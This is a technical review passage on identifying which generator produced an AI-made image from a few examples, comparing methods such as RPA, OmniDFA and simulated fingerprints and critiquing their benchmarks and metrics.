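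LIDA's network first learns to recognise objects in photographs processed this way. It then trains briefly on the few examples and an equal number of photographs, so its features aren't frozen. This training pulls each generator's images towards a common centre and pushes generated images away from real ones. LIDA then gives each test image the label of the most similar stored example. Its accuracy was 54.1% with five examples and 54.0% with ten.

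RPA's lead with ten examples is too large to be luck. Its lead with one example is less certain, because RPA's score varied by about 3.5 points depending on which examples were drawn, and LIDA's may have varied as much. The lead also doesn't show that RPA is the better design, because RPA had already been trained on nearly 19,000 generated images or more, while LIDA's earlier training used none.

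Both methods had trouble with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, which share an architecture. With ten examples, LIDA correctly labelled 98.5% of BigGAN's images but only 13.1% of Wukong's. A method that recognised the other six classes perfectly and guessed among these three would score 78%, so RPA's 72% may be close to what is possible without telling the three apart. These three generators aren't entirely new to RPA, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is in both OpenFake and DRAGON.

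The comparison lacks an important control, RPA trained from scratch on the same ten examples, so it is unclear how much of the 72% depends on features learned from other generators. On DRAGON, RPA trained from scratch with eight images per generator reached about 64%, even though it had to choose among 25 generators. It might do worse on GenImage, where images are mostly smaller and provide fewer patches. The frozen version does have the practical advantage that fitting its final layer takes less than four seconds.

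### Transferring features between benchmarks

Livne and colleagues also tested whether features learned on one large benchmark work on another. They again froze the features and fitted a new final layer, but this time on the second benchmark's full training set, which has 750 labelled images per generator.

| Features from | Test on | Accuracy with frozen features | Accuracy when RPA trains fully on the test benchmark |
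|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | DRAGON | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| DRAGON | OpenFake | 86.8% | 95.0% |

The transfer shows that the features are reusable, but it doesn't show that RPA could identify DRAGON's generators after training only on OpenFake, because the new layer learned to identify them from 18,750 labelled DRAGON images. The result is still strong, since USIA, which classifies frozen CLIP features, scored only 52.1% on DRAGON. Image size can't explain much of the result, because images from 20 of DRAGON's 25 generators are the same size.

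The two sets of generators overlap, although Livne and colleagues call them disjoint. For example, both include Juggernaut and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Scores for only the generators absent from the first benchmark would be better evidence about new generators.

In the weaker direction, from DRAGON to OpenFake, 83% of the errors were between members of the same family, mostly Flux and SDXL. Livne and colleagues suggest that the network never learned to separate members of these families because DRAGON has only single examples of them. This explanation fits Flux, which has one model in DRAGON, but not SDXL, which appears there with six derivatives. Differences in OpenFake's prompts, settings and image sizes may also matter.

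In a third test, they extended a network trained on 17 OpenFake generators to all 27 by refitting the final layer with full labelled data. Accuracy on the ten new generators was 85.1%, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. Refitting took about two minutes and changed only 0.4% of the network's weights, but a forensic laboratory would still need hundreds of images from each new generator unless a few examples turned out to be enough.

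### Training for new generators

OmniDFA is an attempt to learn features that can identify a new generator from only a few examples. Like DNA-Det, it trains with contrastive learning. At test time, it averages the features of ten examples from each new generator and assigns each test image to the generator with the closest average.

*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, the OmniDFA paper, also introduced OmniFake, a dataset of 1.17 million images from 45 generators. The researchers divided the generators into three groups of 15. They trained the network on two groups and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each group was tested once. Each test had 10,000 rounds with randomly chosen examples, and the network had to choose among either five or all 15 of the unseen generators.

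| Method | Five unseen generators | Fifteen unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDFA | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| FSD | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| OCC-CLIP | 58.8% | 39.2% |
| POSE | 50.9% | 33.5% |
| DNA-Det | 49.5% | 28.3% |
| Chance | 20.0% | 6.7% |

These scores are well above chance, even though the networks had never trained on the test generators. The number of candidates again matters a lot, as adding ten more lowered OmniDFA's score by nearly 22 points, so RPA's 72% among nine classes can't be ranked directly against either column.

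OmniDFA's lead over FSD is only one or two percentage points, and FSD was slightly ahead on one group of 15 generators. The choice of test group mattered far more: OmniDFA's accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 60.3% across groups of 15. Running 10,000 rounds makes each group's average precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on other new generators.

The dataset excludes fine-tunes, so these scores don't measure how well OmniDFA would recognise a new version of SDXL. The dataset's generators still aren't completely independent, because two of them, Flux and HiDream, share an autoencoder.

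### Choosing the examples

Examples work best when they show the same kind of subject as the test image, as Li and colleagues found with CLIP. They also tried networks trained specifically to recognise generators, again with ten candidate generators and ten examples of each:

| Features | Random examples | Examples from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, middle layer | 67.1% | 85.3% |
| Network from *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* | 79.3% | 86.1% |
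| OmniDFA | 71.7% | 74.8% |
| LIDA | 18.2% | 22.2% |

Matching the subject helped the specialised networks less, perhaps because their features contain less information about the subject. OmniDFA's score may be somewhat inflated, because its training data included some of the same generator families. LIDA's score may be too low, because Li and colleagues describe it as a pretrained representation and so may have skipped training it on the examples.

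Accuracy also depends on how a method combines the examples. CLIP scored its 67.1% and 85.3% by choosing the generator with the single most similar example. Averaging the similarity over all ten examples instead lowered these scores to 54.5% and 76.0%. The loss was larger with random examples, probably because most of them show other subjects and add mostly noise to the average.

Matching subjects saves fewer labelled images than these results suggest. An investigator needs 60 images per generator to have ten examples for each of six categories, and 50 random images already gave 86.2%. Li and colleagues reached 93.2% on images made from COCO captions, but they chose the ten most similar examples for each test image from a pool of about 3,900 per generator, so this isn't really a few-example result. Matching is useful in practice when investigators know the subject in advance, as with a set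 of fake portraits, and can collect examples to match.

Investigators who can run the candidate generators can also describe the test image in words and have each generator make new images from that description. With two examples per generator, this gave 69.6%, compared with 66.5% for existing images from the same category and 46.2% for random ones. With ten, however, the existing images from the same category did better, at 85.3% against 77.5%. New images from one description may be too alike for additional ones to help much. Using ten examples from each of ten generators also requires 100 new images for every test image.

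Having a few examples of some generators does little to help reject images from generators with no examples. When Li and colleagues left out one generator at a time and used CLIP's similarity scores to reject its images, the AUROC was 73.7% with matched examples and 66.2% with random ones. JPEG compression at quality 70 also reduced accuracy with matched examples from 85.3% to 40.8%, or to 50.3% with the layer that worked best on compressed images.

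### Learning from simulated fingerprints

Collecting images from dozens of generators takes a lot of work, and a network trained on them may learn traces that future generators don't leave. In *One for All*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) add artificial fingerprints to photographs instead of using generated images.

They pass each photograph through an autoencoder whose decoder changes its design at random. The decoder has up to three levels. Each level uses one of four upsampling methods, followed by one or two blocks. A block contains a convolution, one of three activation functions and one of three types of normalisation, in any of six orders. This gives $3 \times 3 \times 6 = 54$ possible blocks. The number of designs for one level is therefore

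$$4 \times (54 + 54^2) = 11{,}880,$$

and three levels give about $11{,}880^3 \approx 1.7$ trillion designs. The number sounds more impressive than it is. All the designs are paths through one trained network, so many of their fingerprints may be nearly identical.

A second network learns to recognise which images were processed by the same design. Its input is the frequency spectrum of the noise left after a denoising filter removes most of the scene. Some training batches contain the same photographs processed by several designs, so that the network can't use the subject of a photograph to tell the designs apart.

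To test a new generator, Fei and colleagues provide 100 of its images. The network compares a test image with each one, estimates the probability that the two share a source, and averages the results. The generator needs no further training, but the method does need these labelled examples. Each test compares the target with one other generator, and chance is 50%:

| Method | AUROC on DMDetection (10 generators) | AUROC on AIGCBenchmark (9 generators) |
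|---|---|---|
| Simulated fingerprints | 94.1% | 83.1% |
| CLIP | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| DINO | 68.7% | 57.5% |
| Earlier network for comparing pairs of images | 37.9% | 48.9% |

The paper lists average scores on DMDetection of 68.7% for CLIP and 77.6% for DINO, but the scores for individual generators show that these two averages are swapped. The lead over the best alternative is therefore about 16 points, not the 25 the paper reports.

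Results on AIGCBenchmark varied widely between pairs of generators. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, the standard deviation across the generators each was compared with was 20 to 26 points. The method may separate these three from most other generators but barely from each other, which would explain the spread. As with OCC-CLIP, a good average in one-against-one tests doesn't show how often the method would pick the right generator from all the candidates.

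Fei and colleagues also report open-set classification rates (OSCR) of 88.48% on OSMA and 85.08% on GenImage. For these tests they used a different setup, adding a classifier trained on generated images from the known models, with simulated fingerprints as training examples for the "unknown" label. The results suggest that the features are useful, but they don't show how well the method performs without generated training images.

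The OSMA figure is also hard to interpret. It averages the method's scores on new seeds, new architectures, new training sets, and all unknown models together. The combined score was 81.6%, only about a point more than POSE's. Yet the scores for the three separate groups were 97.1%, 82.2% and 93.0%, and a combined score can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three groups by their number of models would give about 89%, and the same calculation reproduces POSE's published combined score exactly. At least one of Fei and colleagues' figures must therefore be wrong or come from different images, and the true lead over POSE could be from one to nine points.

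On GenImage, the lead over the best earlier method was 4.3 points, which is smaller than the variation between the five splits.

### Measuring a search

Sometimes an investigator wants to find every image from a new generator in a large collection. The method ranks the collection by similarity to a few example images, and the evaluation score should reflect the whole ranking instead of only the top result.

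Average precision does this. If the collection contains $K$ images from the generator, and the $i$-th of them appears at rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all the searches or generators in the test. Suppose an investigator searches eight images for those from generator A:

| Rank | Similarity | True source |
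|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A |
| 2 | 0.90 | B |
| 3 | 0.85 | A |
| 4 | 0.70 | C |
| 5 | 0.60 | B |
| 6 | 0.55 | A |
| 7 | 0.40 | C |
| 8 | 0.30 | B |

A's images are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, so the average precision is $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{6}\right) \approx 0.72$. A perfect ranking would score 1.

Another measure is recall at a fixed false-match rate. The threshold is set so that a chosen share of the images from other sources pass, and recall is the share of the target's images that pass. Here, a false-match rate of 20% allows one of the five images from B and C to pass. A threshold of 0.80 gives that rate and accepts two of A's three images, so recall is 67%.

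mAP depends on the number of stored images, even when the ranking is random. With one stored image from each of nine classes, a random ranking would average about 31%, because the only correct image is equally likely to be at any rank from 1 to 9. With ten from each, it would average about 15%. LIDA's mAP on GenImage fell from 61.5% with one example per class to 51.6% with ten, but its lead over a random ranking grew from about 30 points to 36.

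### Searching for new face forgeries

Wang and colleagues used both measures in the retrieval test of their DeepfakeGenome benchmark. Using networks trained on the same 36 algorithms as before, they searched for images from 65 algorithms applied to faces from other collections. For the recall scores, each query was the average of the features of ten randomly chosen images from one algorithm. They call the error rate a "false rejection rate", presumably because a blacklist would wrongly reject those images.

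| Method | mAP | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (CLIP, mostly preserved) | 57.5% | 86.1% | 77.3% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 55.1% | 83.6% | 73.6% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 36.2% | 64.6% | 45.4% |
| NPR | 33.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| RepMix | 29.5% | 45.9% | 27.9% |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 27.6% | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| DNA-Det | 15.4% | 21.5% | 12.6% |

The benchmark has 100 algorithms, so at least one of the 65 must also be among the 36 used for training. But most of the 65 were new, and finding 86% of an algorithm's images from ten examples is promising.

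A false-match rate of 1% can still be too high in practice. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images from the new algorithm and 99,000 others. At a 1% false-match rate, Effort would correctly match about 860 images and wrongly match 990. At 0.1%, it would correctly match about 770 and wrongly match 99, which is much more useful for an investigation.

Accuracy on known algorithms was a poor predictor of performance on this test. Fine-tuned DINOv2 had the highest accuracy on known algorithms, but its mAP here was about 20 points below that of the best CLIP-based methods. Adding contrastive learning to fine-tuned CLIP lowered its mAP from 55.1% to 42.3%, although the same general approach had greatly helped DNA-Det recognise retrained GANs. Wang and colleagues found that adding contrastive learning packed CLIP's features into fewer dimensions. Training that makes known classes compact may discard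 differences that would help tell new classes apart.

Combining different kinds of evidence worked better. Wang and colleagues paired Effort with the version of CLIP trained on shuffled images, which relies more on fine detail. The combination reached an mAP of 65.4% and a recall of 86.0% at the 0.1% rate.

### When examples make the match too easy

The examples and test images in a few-shot test usually come from the same dataset. If each generator's images also share a size, file format or subject, a method can match images by those properties instead of by the generator's fingerprint.

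On GenImage, a rule that looked only at image size could correctly label half of the generated images and nearly all the photographs, most of which have other sizes. It would score about $5/9 = 56\%$ after seeing one example per generator, slightly more than LIDA achieved with ten. We can't rule out from LIDA's score alone that it relies on size. RPA's 72% is clearly higher than the rule's score, though size could still contribute through the scale of objects in its patches.

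OmniFake has a similar weakness. Images from 27 of its generators come from existing datasets and online collections, while the researchers generated images from the other 18 using a common pool of prompts. Subjects, sizes and compression may therefore differ between generators. OmniDFA's training includes compression and blur, which should make it less sensitive to file quality but doesn't remove differences in subject.

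Fei and colleagues tested the effect of subject directly, using StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 models trained on either human or animal faces. These are the averages over all the pairs they compared:

| Method | AUROC, different subjects | AUROC, same subject |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96% | 55% |
| Simulated fingerprints | 89% | 94% |

CLIP separated animals from people almost perfectly, but was close to chance when both generators produced the same subject. A benchmark with a different subject for each generator would make CLIP look excellent at attribution. The simulated fingerprints didn't have this problem, which is good evidence that the network learned something other than the subject.

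DeepfakeGenome has no comparable control, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its unmatched content may affect the retrieval scores. Shuffling 14-pixel squares lowered CLIP's mAP by less than a point, so the layout of the face probably isn't the main clue. But skin tones, lighting and compression survive shuffling, and they could lead a search to images from the same source collection. Adding images of the same faces, forged by other algorithms, would show how often the search matches images by collection instead of by algorithm.

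DRAGON would allow a better-controlled few-shot test. Researchers could freeze the features RPA learned from OpenFake and fit a new final layer on ten images from each DRAGON generator that outputs 1024 × 1024 pixels, leaving out any generator that is also in OpenFake. The training images could come from 100 of DRAGON's object classes and the test images from the other 900. Since the images would all be the same size and the generators all received the same prompts, neither size nor subject would reveal the source. Comparing the results with those of RPA trained from scratch on the same images would show how much the features learned from other generators help.
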